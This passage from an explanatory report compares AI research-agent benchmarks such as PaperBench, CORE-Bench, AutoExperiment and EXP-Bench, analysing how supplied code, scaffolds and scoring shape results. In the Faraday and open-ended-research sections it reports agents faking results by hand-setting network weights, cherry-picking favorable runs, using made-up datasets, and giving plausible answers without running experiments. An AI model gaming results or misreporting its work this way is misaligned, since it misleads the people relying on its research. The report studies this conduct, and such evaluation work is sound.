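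The agent did somewhat better when it could keep going in a single session. Malena won significantly more medals than all four rules. It also chose its final submission more reliably, losing 1.9 percentile points by not picking its best program, compared with 6.8 when every session started again. Brilliantov and colleagues think this is because Malena uses the same test throughout, so its scores are comparable. An agent on a suite that supplies the scoring code has that advantage from the start.

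Records of Malena's runs show that it spent little time building its pipeline. With both GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, another open-weight model, it wrote one general pipeline and spent the rest of the run changing parts of it, reusing its trained networks and the code that loads the data. Toward the end, it focused on combining the predictions of several models. With GLM 5.2, results improved quickly in the first few hours and leveled off after about five to ten hours, with occasional jumps later.

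The later hours of a run can still decide whether an agent wins a medal. *ScienceFlow* (2026), which describes one of the four scaffolds in that comparison, gives the time of each medal-level result over three runs of all 75 contests. The system had reached that level in at least one run on 35 contests after four hours, and on 54 by the end. On about a third of those 54 contests, it therefore first reached medal level after hour four, when it would usually have had a working program. Some of those late medals may have come from models that took many hours to train. Even so, a large part of an agent's medal rate on MLE-bench now seems to depend on how well it improves code it wrote earlier in the run.

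## PaperBench and CORE-Bench: reproducing a paper without and with its authors' code

On MLE-bench, an agent can improve its first program because it can score each new version on data it has held back. An agent reproducing a research paper has no such score. It has to work out which experiments the paper describes, write the code, run it and check the results against the published ones. PaperBench tests this and does not allow the agent to use the authors' code, while CORE-Bench supplies that code for the agent to run. The two benchmarks use different papers and grading, but comparing them helps show which part of the work agents find hard.

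### Twenty papers and 8,316 requirements

PaperBench uses 20 papers that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, chose for special presentation in 2024. Starace and colleagues left out papers that needed several machines, a closed model such as GPT-4 or new data from people. They wrote a rubric for each paper with one of its authors, and the 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements in total.

In PaperBench, the agent gets the paper, some clarifications from its authors, internet access and one GPU. Ten of the 646 runs used the authors' repository or another banned website, and the researchers scored those runs 0.

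The agent must submit its code with a script that runs all the experiments. The evaluators then copy everything to a fresh machine and run the script there, which helps them tell real results from numbers that the agent wrote into a file.

The rubrics contain three kinds of requirement. A code requirement is met if the program for an experiment looks correct, an execution requirement if the script ran it, and a result requirement if the outcome agrees with the paper. An agent can therefore earn credit for code that never runs.

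Here is an invented rubric for a paper that proposes a new training rule and compares it with an older one. The numbers in brackets are weights.

| Branch | Requirement | Kind | Share of total score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method (2) | The code contains the new rule (2) | Code | 26.7% | Pass |
| Method (2) | The code uses the paper's training schedule (1) | Code | 13.3% | Fail |
| Comparison (3) | The code compares both rules (1) | Code | 15% | Pass |
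| Comparison (3) | All the comparison runs finish (1) | Execution | 15% | Fail |
| Comparison (3) | The new rule wins by about the reported margin (2) | Result | 30% | Fail |

The method branch scores 2/3, because the requirement that passed has two of the three units of weight. The comparison branch scores 1/4. The replication score combines the two branches:

$$\frac{2 \times \frac{2}{3} + 3 \times \frac{1}{4}}{2 + 3} \approx 0.42$$

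This agent scores 42% without completing the paper's main comparison. If it had also used the right schedule, it would have scored 55%.

Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues use o3-mini, an OpenAI model, as the judge, at a cost of about $66 per attempt. They compared its decisions with human grades on partial replications of five papers. The judge's F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. It was most reliable on result requirements (0.94) and least on code requirements (0.72), which it has to grade by reading the code without running it.

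### Scores in 2025

The next table breaks down the results by kind of requirement for three of the six models in the original test. The other three models scored between 3.2% and 6.0% overall. BasicAgent is a simple scaffold that lets the model stop at any point. IterativeAgent removes that option and prompts the model to take one small step at a time. The agents had 12 hours per paper unless the table gives another limit.

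| Model and scaffold | Replication score | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 16.1% | 27.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 26.0% | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| o3-mini, BasicAgent | 2.6% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
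| o3-mini, IterativeAgent | 8.5% | 16.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Machine-learning PhDs, three papers, 48 hours | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

Changing the scaffold reversed the order of the two best models. IterativeAgent nearly doubled o1's score but lowered Claude's by almost a quarter. Starace and colleagues think IterativeAgent's prompts suit OpenAI's reasoning models better, and suspect Claude would do best with BasicAgent's prompts and no option to stop early.

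All of o1's gain came from writing more code. Its score on code requirements more than doubled, while its execution score fell by less than the margin of error. Keeping the model working for the full 12 hours therefore didn't get more of its experiments to run.

For the human comparison, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning and let them use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Three people attempted each paper, and the researchers used the best attempt. On three papers, these best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1 on the same papers. The comparison favors the humans, because o1's score seems to be an average over repeated runs rather than its best run.

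o1 was ahead at first, but its score mostly leveled off after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about 24 hours. It gained its lead simply by writing a lot of code quickly, so an early lead over people is not specific to tasks that supply code.

### Writing the code or running it

Starace and colleagues conclude that models are good at writing a lot of code but not at integrating, testing and running it. The running times support this, since the agents' scripts ran for only 5.5 minutes on average when the evaluators allowed up to 12 hours. Some may have crashed, and others may have run only tiny versions of the experiments, but few can have trained large networks in that time.

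PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant, grades only the code requirements and never runs the script. With IterativeAgent, o1 scored 43.4% on it and 43.3% on the code requirements of the full test. Its code was no better when it didn't have to run experiments, which suggests that running them in the full test hadn't taken time away from writing code.

o1's scores on the code-only variant are also a poor guide to its scores on the full test. The correlation between them is 0.48, so one accounts for only about 23% of the variation in the other.

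o1 also had trouble writing the code, not just running it. It met 43% of the code requirements, while the participants with PhD training met 72%. Coding mistakes that the judge missed probably also caused some of o1's execution failures.

A rough calculation shows how much each weakness lowered o1's score. If o1 had met the execution and result requirements as often as it met the code requirements, its total would have been about 43% instead of 24.4%, a gain of 19 points. If it had instead written code as well as the human participants but run no more of it, its code score would have risen by 29 points. The scores in the table imply that code requirements carry a little over half of the total weight, so this would have added about 15 or 16 points to its total.

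By this estimate, writing worse code than people lowered o1's score about as much as failing to run the code it had written correctly. The estimate treats the 20 papers as having the same weights, and it uses a human score from only three of them. The human participants' scores also fell, from 72% on code to 20% on execution and 9% on results, so part of the drop comes from how much work the experiments require rather than from a weakness specific to agents.

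### CORE-Bench: running code that already exists

CORE-Bench, which Siegel and colleagues introduced in 2024, requires agents to write little code. On its hardest level, the agent gets only the code from a published paper. It has to install the dependencies, run the code, and answer questions about the paper from the output and figures. The agent doesn't have to improve the code, so this differs from the supplied-code tasks discussed so far. The test is closer to PaperBench's execution requirements, except that the paper's authors wrote the code.

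The maintainers' leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows how much the scaffold matters even when agents have the paper's code. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 77.78% of the tasks in Claude Code, with a setup submitted by the researcher Nicholas Carlini. Its best score in any other entry was 42.22%, so it scored no higher than that in the maintainers' own scaffold. The maintainers then checked the Claude Code run by hand, corrected some grading errors and raised its score to 95.5%. They have since declared the benchmark solved.

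All the scores are consistent with a set of 45 tasks. If there were 45, changing the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 19 tasks to 35, and the manual check added another 8. The scaffold's effect is the rise from 42.22% to 77.78%, both uncorrected scores, because the leaderboard gives a manually corrected score only for the Claude Code run.

| Model | In Claude Code | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|
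| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.78% | 42.22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.22% | 44.44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.67% | 33.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.22% | 51.11% |

Claude Code helped three of the four models but not Claude Opus 4.1. Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of a few tasks may be chance, though a gain of 16 tasks is less likely to be.

Two models from PaperBench's original test, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also appear on the CORE-Bench leaderboard. DeepSeek-R1 solved at most 9% of the CORE-Bench tasks and scored 6.0% on PaperBench, while Gemini 2.0 Flash solved at most 11% and scored 3.2%. The two scales differ because CORE-Bench gives no partial credit, but both models clearly had trouble getting results even from code that someone else had written. Weakness at writing code therefore can't fully explain the low PaperBench scores of early 2025. A better scaffold might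 have helped these models on CORE-Bench too.

By the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the best agents could run most of the code published with papers. We can't infer from this how much of PaperBench they could do. AutoExperiment comes closer to a direct comparison by removing more and more code from the same task.

### Later scores and memorized code

Recent claims about PaperBench often refer to the code-only variant. Websites that collect benchmark results list 93.0% for Qwen3.8 Max, a 2026 model from Alibaba, which ran the test itself. This score is for code only, so it should be compared with o1's 43.4% on the same variant rather than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21.0% on the full benchmark. It is also far above the 72.4% that people achieved on the code requirements of three papers, although those people also had to run their experiments.

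Starace and colleagues fitted a line to o1's results that relates the two tests:

$$\text{full score} \approx 0.45 \times \text{code-only score} + 0.05$$

On that line, a code-only score of 0.93 would give a full score of about 0.47. This illustrates how far apart the two scores can be, but it isn't a forecast for Qwen3.8 Max, because the line describes a 2024 model that rarely got its experiments to run. A newer model may be much better at that.

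High scores from new models may also partly reflect memory. The authors' code for almost all the papers has been online since about 2024. PaperBench can stop an agent from opening those pages during a run, but the model may already have seen them in training. Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent to have affected the models they tested, but warned that later models might have been trained on solutions.

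Memorized code would act as hidden starter code, as on MLE-bench, and would help most on the code-only variant, where an agent gets full credit for a program that looks right. But the authors' repositories are often incomplete and lack the script that PaperBench requires, so even perfect recall wouldn't guarantee a high score on the full benchmark.

### Full reproduction in 2026

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) gives better evidence of how current agents do at full reproduction, though not in machine learning. Its 93 tasks come from papers in fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics. The agent must reproduce one main result with specialized simulation software, within a time limit of 4 to 72 hours. It receives the paper, a task description and an editable starter folder containing a script. The evaluators later run that script from scratch and grade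 only its output. To limit contamination, they have released only 12 of the tasks.

The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, earned 59.08% of the available credit on average. It fully reproduced 13 of the 93 results (13.98%), meaning it scored above 90% on them. Qwen3.8 Max earned 46.76% of the credit and fully reproduced five results. On 71 tasks, none of the ten agents achieved full reproduction.

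Like PaperBench, PaperBenchX divides its requirements into three kinds. Modeling covers setting up the experiment, execution covers running it, and validation covers analyzing the output and showing that it supports the paper's claim. The table lists them beside the nearest PaperBench categories.

| Agent and suite | Code or modeling | Execution | Results or validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with IterativeAgent, PaperBench | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
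| Average of ten agents, PaperBenchX | 62.7% | 61.8% | 42.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, PaperBenchX | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |

The table shows that agents lose credit at different stages on the two tests. On PaperBench, o1 lost nearly all its credit between writing code and running it. On PaperBenchX, agents do about as well at running experiments as at setting them up, but score about 19 points lower on whether the results support the claim. The table doesn't measure progress from one test to the other, because their fields, software and grading differ.

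Good modeling and execution were seldom enough for a full reproduction. Wu and colleagues found that only 53 of the 304 attempts scoring at least 80% on both passed the 90% mark overall. A simulation can finish without error and still represent the wrong physical system. In a task about coupling light into an optical chip, GPT-6 Astra received full credit for execution but only 41.9% for validation.

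*PRBench* (2026) found a similar pattern on 30 physics papers. Several agents understood the methods moderately well but failed to reproduce the data accurately. The best score was 34%, and no agent completed a reproduction from beginning to end.

### Directing the same coding agent better

If agents can now write and run most of the code, how they use it matters more. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a small model, Faraday, to direct a much larger coding agent. Faraday chooses which experiments to run, checks the results, and can delegate the coding to GPT-5.5 in Codex. The researchers compared Faraday with GPT-5.5 working alone in Codex and with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

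The Replica suite has 310 tasks from 100 papers, each smaller than PaperBench's. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one figure removed and has one hour and a seventh of a GPU to reproduce that figure. If the original experiment is too large, the agent has to design a smaller one that still tests the same claim.

Faraday scored higher than both Claude and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the tasks from papers that apply AI to the sciences, none of which it had seen in training. On these tasks, it beat Claude by an average of 6% and GPT-5.5 by 8%. It also won 73% of the machine-learning tasks, but it had trained on those. Without the training, the same small model did worse than all the other agents even though it could also call on GPT-5.5, so the gain came from how Faraday used its coding tool. Rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds barely helped it catch up.

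In one task, for example, the paper had trained a small recurrent network to produce a signal at regular intervals. When training failed, Faraday's coding agent began to set the network's weights by hand, which would have produced the right figure without testing whether such a network can learn the task. Faraday stopped it and found settings that made training work. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered the network toward the desired signal with a special starting point and extra training targets, then selected a favorable version of the network.

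The evidence that Faraday is better depends heavily on an AI judge. Faraday learned by maximizing that judge's scores, and the same judge then compared it with its rivals. On tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed, the judge's rankings had a correlation of 0.19 with human experts' rankings, where 1 means the same order. The experts' correlation with one another was only a little higher, at 0.30. Separately, experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, but Falck and colleagues had picked cases in which the judge strongly favored Faraday.

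Replica also shows that memory is hard to separate from difficulty. Every agent did worse on more recent papers. Falck and colleagues suggest that models have seen less about those papers in training, and that newer experiments need more computing power and are harder to scale down.

### Research questions with no published answer

Testing agents on unpublished papers avoids the problem of memorized code. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for GPUs. It had to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference, which an author of the original paper then reviewed.

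These agents received only a question and had to choose the method, data and evidence themselves, whereas a PaperBench agent can read in the paper which experiments to run and what results to expect.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers criticized the choice of data and experiments and found that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. The agents had proposed directions much like the original authors', but abandoned them after tests on small datasets that the agents had made up or picked by hand, and presented these weak negative results as findings.

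The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received a recommendation to accept. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both agents finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Starace and colleagues also found that most of the models they tested stopped early, often without a working replication, whereas these agents had working code but stopped before they had a convincing answer.

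Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so the scaffold alone probably doesn't explain them. The evidence comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers have published the materials for one of the papers so that other experts can judge it.

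The agents built what they needed without any project code to start from, so the rejections aren't evidence that they are especially weak at writing code from scratch. A working codebase would have saved them some time, but they had time and money left over, and it wouldn't have helped them see that their evidence was too weak.

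## AutoExperiment: the same task with more and more code removed

PaperBench and CORE-Bench differ in more than the code they supply. AutoExperiment, the benchmark introduced in *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025), varies the amount of code but keeps the papers and grading the same. It comes closer than the other suites to a within-task comparison, in which the same agent attempts the same task with different amounts of code.

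### One to five missing functions

Kim and colleagues picked out 85 key functions from the codebases of four machine-learning papers. A function is a named block of code that other parts of a program can call. These functions average 26 lines each, and the four codebases contain 23, 33, 14 and 15 of them.

To make a task, the researchers blank out *n* of the functions in one codebase. The agent gets the paper, the rest of the code and the command that starts the experiment. It has to write the missing code, run the experiment and report results within 5% of the original ones. If the original program reached 80% accuracy, for example, anything from 76% to 84% is close enough. A faulty function can therefore pass if it barely affects the final numbers.

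Success rates fell by more than two-thirds when a second function was removed. The last two columns of the table are calculations explained below, not results from the paper.

| Model | One function missing | Two functions missing | Predicted for two | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% | 3.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 4.0 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% | 0.5 points |
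| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% | 5.2 points |

By the time five functions were missing, most models were close to zero.

### Two chances to fail

Kim and colleagues conclude that performance "degrades rapidly" as more functions are removed, and they list writing code over long tasks among the main challenges. But performance could fall rapidly even if agents got no worse at writing each function, because every additional function is another chance to fail.

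Suppose an agent restores any single function with probability *p*, and success on one function has no effect on success with another. The chance of restoring all *n* is then

$$P(n) = p^n$$

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *p* is 0.365 and *p*² is about 0.133, so the predicted fall is from 36.5% to 13.3%, or 23.2 points. The actual fall was 26.9 points. Having two chances to fail accounts for at least 79% of the fall for each of the four models, and for 98% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

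The remaining shortfall may be partly chance. The published rates for two missing functions match 9, 8, 9 and 2 successes in 94 tasks, in the order of the table. If there were 94 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 9 successes where the calculation predicts between 12 and 13, and chance could easily produce that difference. GPT-4o-mini had 2 successes where the calculation predicts about 7. If its true success rate were 7.3%, a result that low would occur only about 3% of the time, so it may have had some extra difficulty when two functions were missing.

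The near-zero results with five missing functions add little to the single-function result, because an agent that restores single functions 36.5% of the time would restore all five about 0.6% of the time. Even at 90% per function, it would restore all five only 59% of the time. To have an even chance of restoring all 23 functions in one of the codebases, it would need to succeed on about 97% of single functions. An agent could therefore look very weak at building a whole codebase without being any worse at writing each part of it.

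The same reasoning has influenced work on time horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would take. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, just as removing a second function would here. Ord offers the model as a baseline for finding deviations, and the shortfalls in the table are such deviations.

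### Where the calculation could mislead

The calculation uses one average success rate, but some functions are harder than others. That variation alone wouldn't change the prediction if AutoExperiment paired functions at random from the whole set. But the two functions in a task come from the same codebase, and codebases can also differ in difficulty.

Suppose an agent restores 60% of single functions in two easy codebases and 10% in two hard ones, with the same number of tasks from each. It succeeds on 35% of all single functions, so the simple calculation predicts 12.3% for pairs. The correct prediction averages the squares for the two kinds of codebase:

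$$\frac{0.60^2 + 0.10^2}{2} = 0.185$$

If the real codebases differ like this, the predictions in the table are too low and the true shortfalls are larger.

The mix of codebases can also change with *n*. The largest codebase has 33 of the 85 functions (39%) but 54% of the possible pairs. If the researchers sampled evenly from all pairs and that codebase was unusually hard, the success rate would fall for that reason alone.

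Errors can also interact. When only one function is missing, the surrounding code works, so a crash probably comes from the new function. When two are missing, the agent may have to work out which one is at fault, or it may write both to fit the same mistaken assumption about the data. But an agent that understands the paper well enough to write one function may find the next one easier, which would raise success above the prediction.

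Tasks with more missing functions also have more test cases, with the average rising from 6.1 to 8.7. If a task counts as solved only when every case passes, and each case passes or fails independently, that rise alone would cut a 36.5% success rate to about 24%. The true effect is probably much smaller, because one faulty function tends to make several cases fail at once.

It is harder to tell how the drop compares with the extra work for a person. In the time-horizon formula of Kwa and colleagues, with β equal to 1, doubling the time a person needs halves the odds of success. A doubling would therefore lower Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 36.5% to 22%, but it fell much further, to 9.6%.

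*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) helps explain why this prediction is so much higher than 13.3%. A curve of this shape can arise even if every task has a constant failure rate, as long as the rates differ between tasks. If so, an easy task stays fairly easy when it gets longer, because the added work is as easy as the rest. The calculation for AutoExperiment assumes instead that an easy first function doesn't make the second any more likely to be easy. Functions in the same codebase probably fall somewhere in between, which would put the expected success rate between 13% and 22%.

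Writing two missing functions may also take a person less than twice as long as writing one, since they only have to read the paper and learn the codebase once. Both points suggest that scores could be falling faster than the extra work explains, which would support the strong form of the claim. But the evidence comes from only four codebases, and testing the claim properly would require timing people on the same tasks with one and two functions missing.

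*Beyond the Leaderboard*, a 2026 review of agent failures, also suggests that longer tasks are disproportionately hard because agents have a limited ability to notice and undo early mistakes. Their chance of staying free of errors would then fall faster than a constant failure rate predicts. The review presents this as a candidate pattern, not an established law.

METR's data give it some support, but not consistently. In METR's earlier data release, Zhao found evidence against a constant or falling failure rate for the five strongest models. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The failure rate could also appear to rise because human time is a loose measure of difficulty. Zhao argues that deciding between these explanations requires observing the same task at several lengths. AutoExperiment comes close to doing that, and a larger version with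 repeated runs could help settle the question.

### What the remaining code reveals

When one function is missing, having the paper hardly helps. Agents succeeded on 30 of the 85 functions (35.3%) with the paper and 29 (34.1%) without it.

This is likely because the rest of a program reveals a lot about any missing part. In an invented example, the missing function is called `contrastive_loss` and takes a batch of image vectors, a batch of text vectors and a temperature. The training loop calls it once per step and adjusts the network to reduce the number it returns. An experienced programmer could guess from this that the function should reward matching images and texts for being close together, and could probably write a standard version without opening the paper. That version would be wrong only if the paper's method differed from the standard one.

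Removing such clues is difficult. *SpecAgent* (2025), a paper on code completion, gives an example in which the researchers deleted a function named `save` from its file, but another file still contained code that called it. Deleting the calls isn't enough, because traces can remain in comments, documentation and the structure of the program. The researchers therefore used an AI agent to search the repository and rewrite everything that referred to the missing function.

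AutoExperiment leaves that information in place, so a task with one missing function tests how well an agent can infer the function from the remaining code as much as how well it can turn a paper into code. As with PaperBench, agents may also benefit from memorized code.

Removing more functions also removes clues about how to write each missing one. If the functions that produce the image and text vectors are also missing, the agent has to decide what those vectors contain before it can write the loss. Without the paper, agents failed completely once four functions were missing.

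This fits the idea that the paper becomes necessary as more code is removed, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. At a success rate of 35.3% per function, even an agent with the paper would restore all four functions only about 1.6% of the time. At that rate, even a hundred tasks could easily produce no successes. A comparison with two missing functions would be more informative, because agents with the paper still succeed often enough for a difference to show.

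The finding is also relevant to the other suites because it means starter code can help an agent in two ways. It reduces how much the agent has to write, and it limits what the missing code can be. An agent starting from an empty folder has neither kind of help, so scores can fall faster than the number of missing lines would suggest, even if the agent writes any fully specified function equally well in both settings.

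### Interaction and repeated attempts

Kim and colleagues also compared models in a fixed scaffold, which takes them through a set sequence of steps, with interactive agents, which are free to open files, run the program, read the error and change their code. The interactive agents were able to do better. Brilliantov and colleagues later found the same for strong models on Kaggle contests.

Interaction should matter more as more code is removed. An agent that has to write only one function can get it right by reading the surrounding code carefully. If it has to write several functions that depend on one another, it is more likely to need a test run to find mismatches, such as one function returning a list where another expects a single number.

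Running the program doesn't reveal every mistake. If a function computes the wrong thing without crashing, the experiment finishes with a result outside the 5% tolerance, and the agent has no error message to work from.

Agents also did much better when they had five attempts at each task and needed only one to succeed. This gain shows that the 36.5% success rate on single functions includes at least some functions that the agent restores on one attempt and fails to restore on another, though its chance of success may still vary between functions. If it always restored the same 36.5% of functions and never restored the rest, repeated attempts wouldn't help.

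Real results usually lie between the two. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the agent succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. If runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets. Some tasks are evidently much easier for an agent than others, but luck still plays a part.

As on MLE-bench, repeated attempts help in practice only if the agent can tell which one succeeded, so Kim and colleagues suggest developing methods for checking the attempts. In a real replication, the agent could compare its results with the published ones, but it might then select a run that matches only by chance. For a new research question, there are no published results to compare with.

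### Five missing functions are far from an empty folder

Removing five functions takes out about 130 lines, at an average of 26 lines each. Five functions are 15% of the key functions in the largest codebase and 36% in the smallest. The agent still has all the less important code, the file structure, the data loading and the command that runs the experiment. PaperBench, where agents must write everything, is far outside this range, and we can't assume that the curve continues smoothly between them.

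AutoExperiment measures how scores change as agents have more to build, but it doesn't measure how well the same agents would improve the complete program either. With no functions missing, the agent would only have to run the code, as in CORE-Bench. With one missing, it starts from a program that can't yet produce a valid result.

The models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025. Kim and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026, and its abstract reports the same rapid decline without giving results for newer models. Current agents would probably restore single functions much more often. If an agent restored 90% of them, the calculation would give 81% for two, so an actual score near 60% would be clear evidence of an extra penalty. The benchmark could therefore distinguish between the explanations better with stronger agents than with those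 in the table.

Several other suites remove functions from research code. According to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), one of them, ResearchCodeBench, has 212 tasks and a best score of 37.3%, achieved by Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is close to the best score on AutoExperiment with one function removed, though the tasks and tests differ. Another suite, *LMR-BENCH*, has 28 tasks from 23 papers on language models, and each task has one or more functions missing.

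*FeatureBench*, a test of general software, comes nearer to the missing comparison. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built its 200 tasks by removing features from 24 Python codebases. They traced which functions each feature used, deleted those that nothing else needed, and checked that the rest of the program still worked. At the first difficulty level, the agent has to restore the feature inside the existing codebase; at the second, it has to build the same functionality from scratch. At both levels it is told the exact names, inputs and outputs that the tests expect, so some design decisions are already made even when it builds from scratch.

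Late-2025 models did poorly on the suite as a whole. Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, completed 11.0% of the tasks, and GPT-5.1-Codex, running in Codex, completed 12.5%. These totals combine the two levels, so they don't show how much the existing code helped. Both models passed over 40% of the tests for the missing features on average, so they often built much of what a task required without completing it. Every task needs more than 100 lines of new code, so even the smallest is about the size of four or five of the missing functions in AutoExperiment.

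*FrontierCS 2* (2026) also deletes code that a paper's authors released, but it keeps that code as a reference solution and measures how well the agent's replacement performs against it. An agent can therefore pass with a different method, whereas an AutoExperiment agent has to reproduce the original results.

### EXP-Bench: the parts without the experiment

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also supplies incomplete starter code, but on a much larger scale, with 461 tasks from 51 papers. Its agents get the research codebase without the scripts that run the particular experiment, and often without instructions for using the codebase. AutoExperiment agents instead get the experiment's script but lack some of the functions it calls.

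The agent also receives a research question and a general description of the method, but it is not allowed to open the paper. It has 40 minutes to choose the variables to compare, write and run the experiment, and answer the question. An AI judge compares its design, code and conclusion with those of the original study, and the evaluators run much of the submitted code on a clean machine. The table gives the two best results, both achieved with the OpenHands scaffold.

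| Model | Design criteria met | Code requirements met | Code that ran | Conclusion correct | All correct, and the code ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18.4% | 20.3% | 15.0% | 21.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0% | 35.0% | 33.2% | 13.4% | 0.4% |

The paper's headline result is that agents completed only 0.5% of experiments. Kon and colleagues kept this figure when they published the paper at ICLR in 2026. It probably represents two successes among the 420 o3-mini attempts whose code the evaluators ran.

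As with AutoExperiment, much of the drop comes from requiring several things to go right at once. Multiplying the four scores gives about 0.1% for o3-mini and 0.2% for Claude, and both models' actual totals were slightly higher. The comparison is rough because the design and code scores are the average share of criteria met, not the probability of getting a whole stage right. But agents were already weak at each stage, which could explain the low total without any special difficulty in combining the stages.

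Agents had trouble both writing the code and running it. Among problems with the code, the most common (39.7%) was leaving out an essential component, such as a training technique the experiment depended on. Among problems with running it, 29.4% came from a badly configured environment, which could lack even basic libraries such as PyTorch, and 23.8% came from faulty scripts or missing files. An agent given most of a research codebase could therefore still fail before its own experimental code affected the result.

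The stage at which Claude 3.5 Haiku failed most depended on the scaffold. With OpenHands, it met 20.6% of the design criteria, and 9.3% of its tested code ran. With IterativeAgent, it met 6.4% of the design criteria, and 25.2% of its tested code ran. Kon and colleagues observed that models in OpenHands often stopped early and gave plausible answers without running the experiment, while those in IterativeAgent worked longer but less effectively. Claude 3.5 Haiku did not complete any experiment with every part correct in either scaffold.

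EXP-Bench removes a fixed set of files for each task, so it doesn't compare results with different amounts of code missing, as AutoExperiment does with one and two missing functions. Evaluators could make a similar comparison on the same EXP-Bench tasks by restoring the experiment scripts for half of the runs. That would show how much of the agents' difficulty comes from assembling an experiment and how much from getting an unfamiliar codebase to run.

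## What remains of the gap after adjusting for difficulty, scaffold and scoring

Restoring EXP-Bench's experiment scripts for half of the runs would change only the supplied code. Comparisons between whole suites also change the tasks, scaffolds and scoring, so more of these comparisons can't establish how much of the gap comes from the supplied code.

### Why two suites are not enough

The log-odds of success are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are 0 at 50%, about 1.4 at 80% and about −1.4 at 20%. A simple model adds up three influences on them:

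$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - d + g\,x$$

Here *a* is the ability of the agent with its scaffold, *d* is the difficulty of the task when no code is supplied, and *x* is 1 if the agent starts from a working baseline and 0 if it starts from nothing, so *g* is the effect of the supplied code.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of the tasks in a supplied-code suite and 30% in a no-code suite, a difference of about 1.25 in log-odds. The scores would be the same if the tasks were equally hard and *g* were 1.25, if the supplied-code tasks were easier by 1.25 and *g* were 0, or if they were easier by 2.25 and *g* were −1.

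Testing more agents doesn't help estimate *g*, because every agent attempts the same two sets of tasks. It can only show whether the gap is larger for some agents than for others. To estimate *g*, a suite must include comparable tasks of both kinds or, better, the same tasks with and without supplied code, so that *d* cancels out.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) fits a similar model to METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The model lets difficulty vary between families of related tasks, even when the tasks take people the same time. Two suites are like two such families, in that one may be harder for AI for reasons unrelated to starter code.

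### Using human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's time-horizon formula, introduced earlier, replaces the unknown *d* with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. That time is the geometric mean of skilled people's times on successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, it is an expert's estimate.

The formula needs a slope, β, and the published horizons imply one. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those it completes half the time. At a factor of five,

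$$\beta = \frac{\log 4}{\log 5} \approx 0.86$$

Values from four to six give slopes from 1.0 down to 0.77. Applying the slope of 0.86 to machine-learning suites is an assumption, since METR's tasks cover software much more broadly.

With this slope, an agent that completes half of eight-hour tasks should complete 20% of 40-hour tasks. Its scores on a suite of eight-hour tasks and a suite of 40-hour tasks can therefore differ by 30 percentage points even if supplied code makes no difference.

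Few suites have a definite place on this scale. RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench have the times or estimates given earlier, but MLAgentBench, AutoExperiment and the four suites built on research codebases have neither.

OpenAI's o3 allows a rough test, because it has a published time horizon of about 110 minutes and results on both RE-Bench and MLE-bench. The table shows the success predicted for o3 from task length alone. The MLE-bench times are assumed values within each complexity band.

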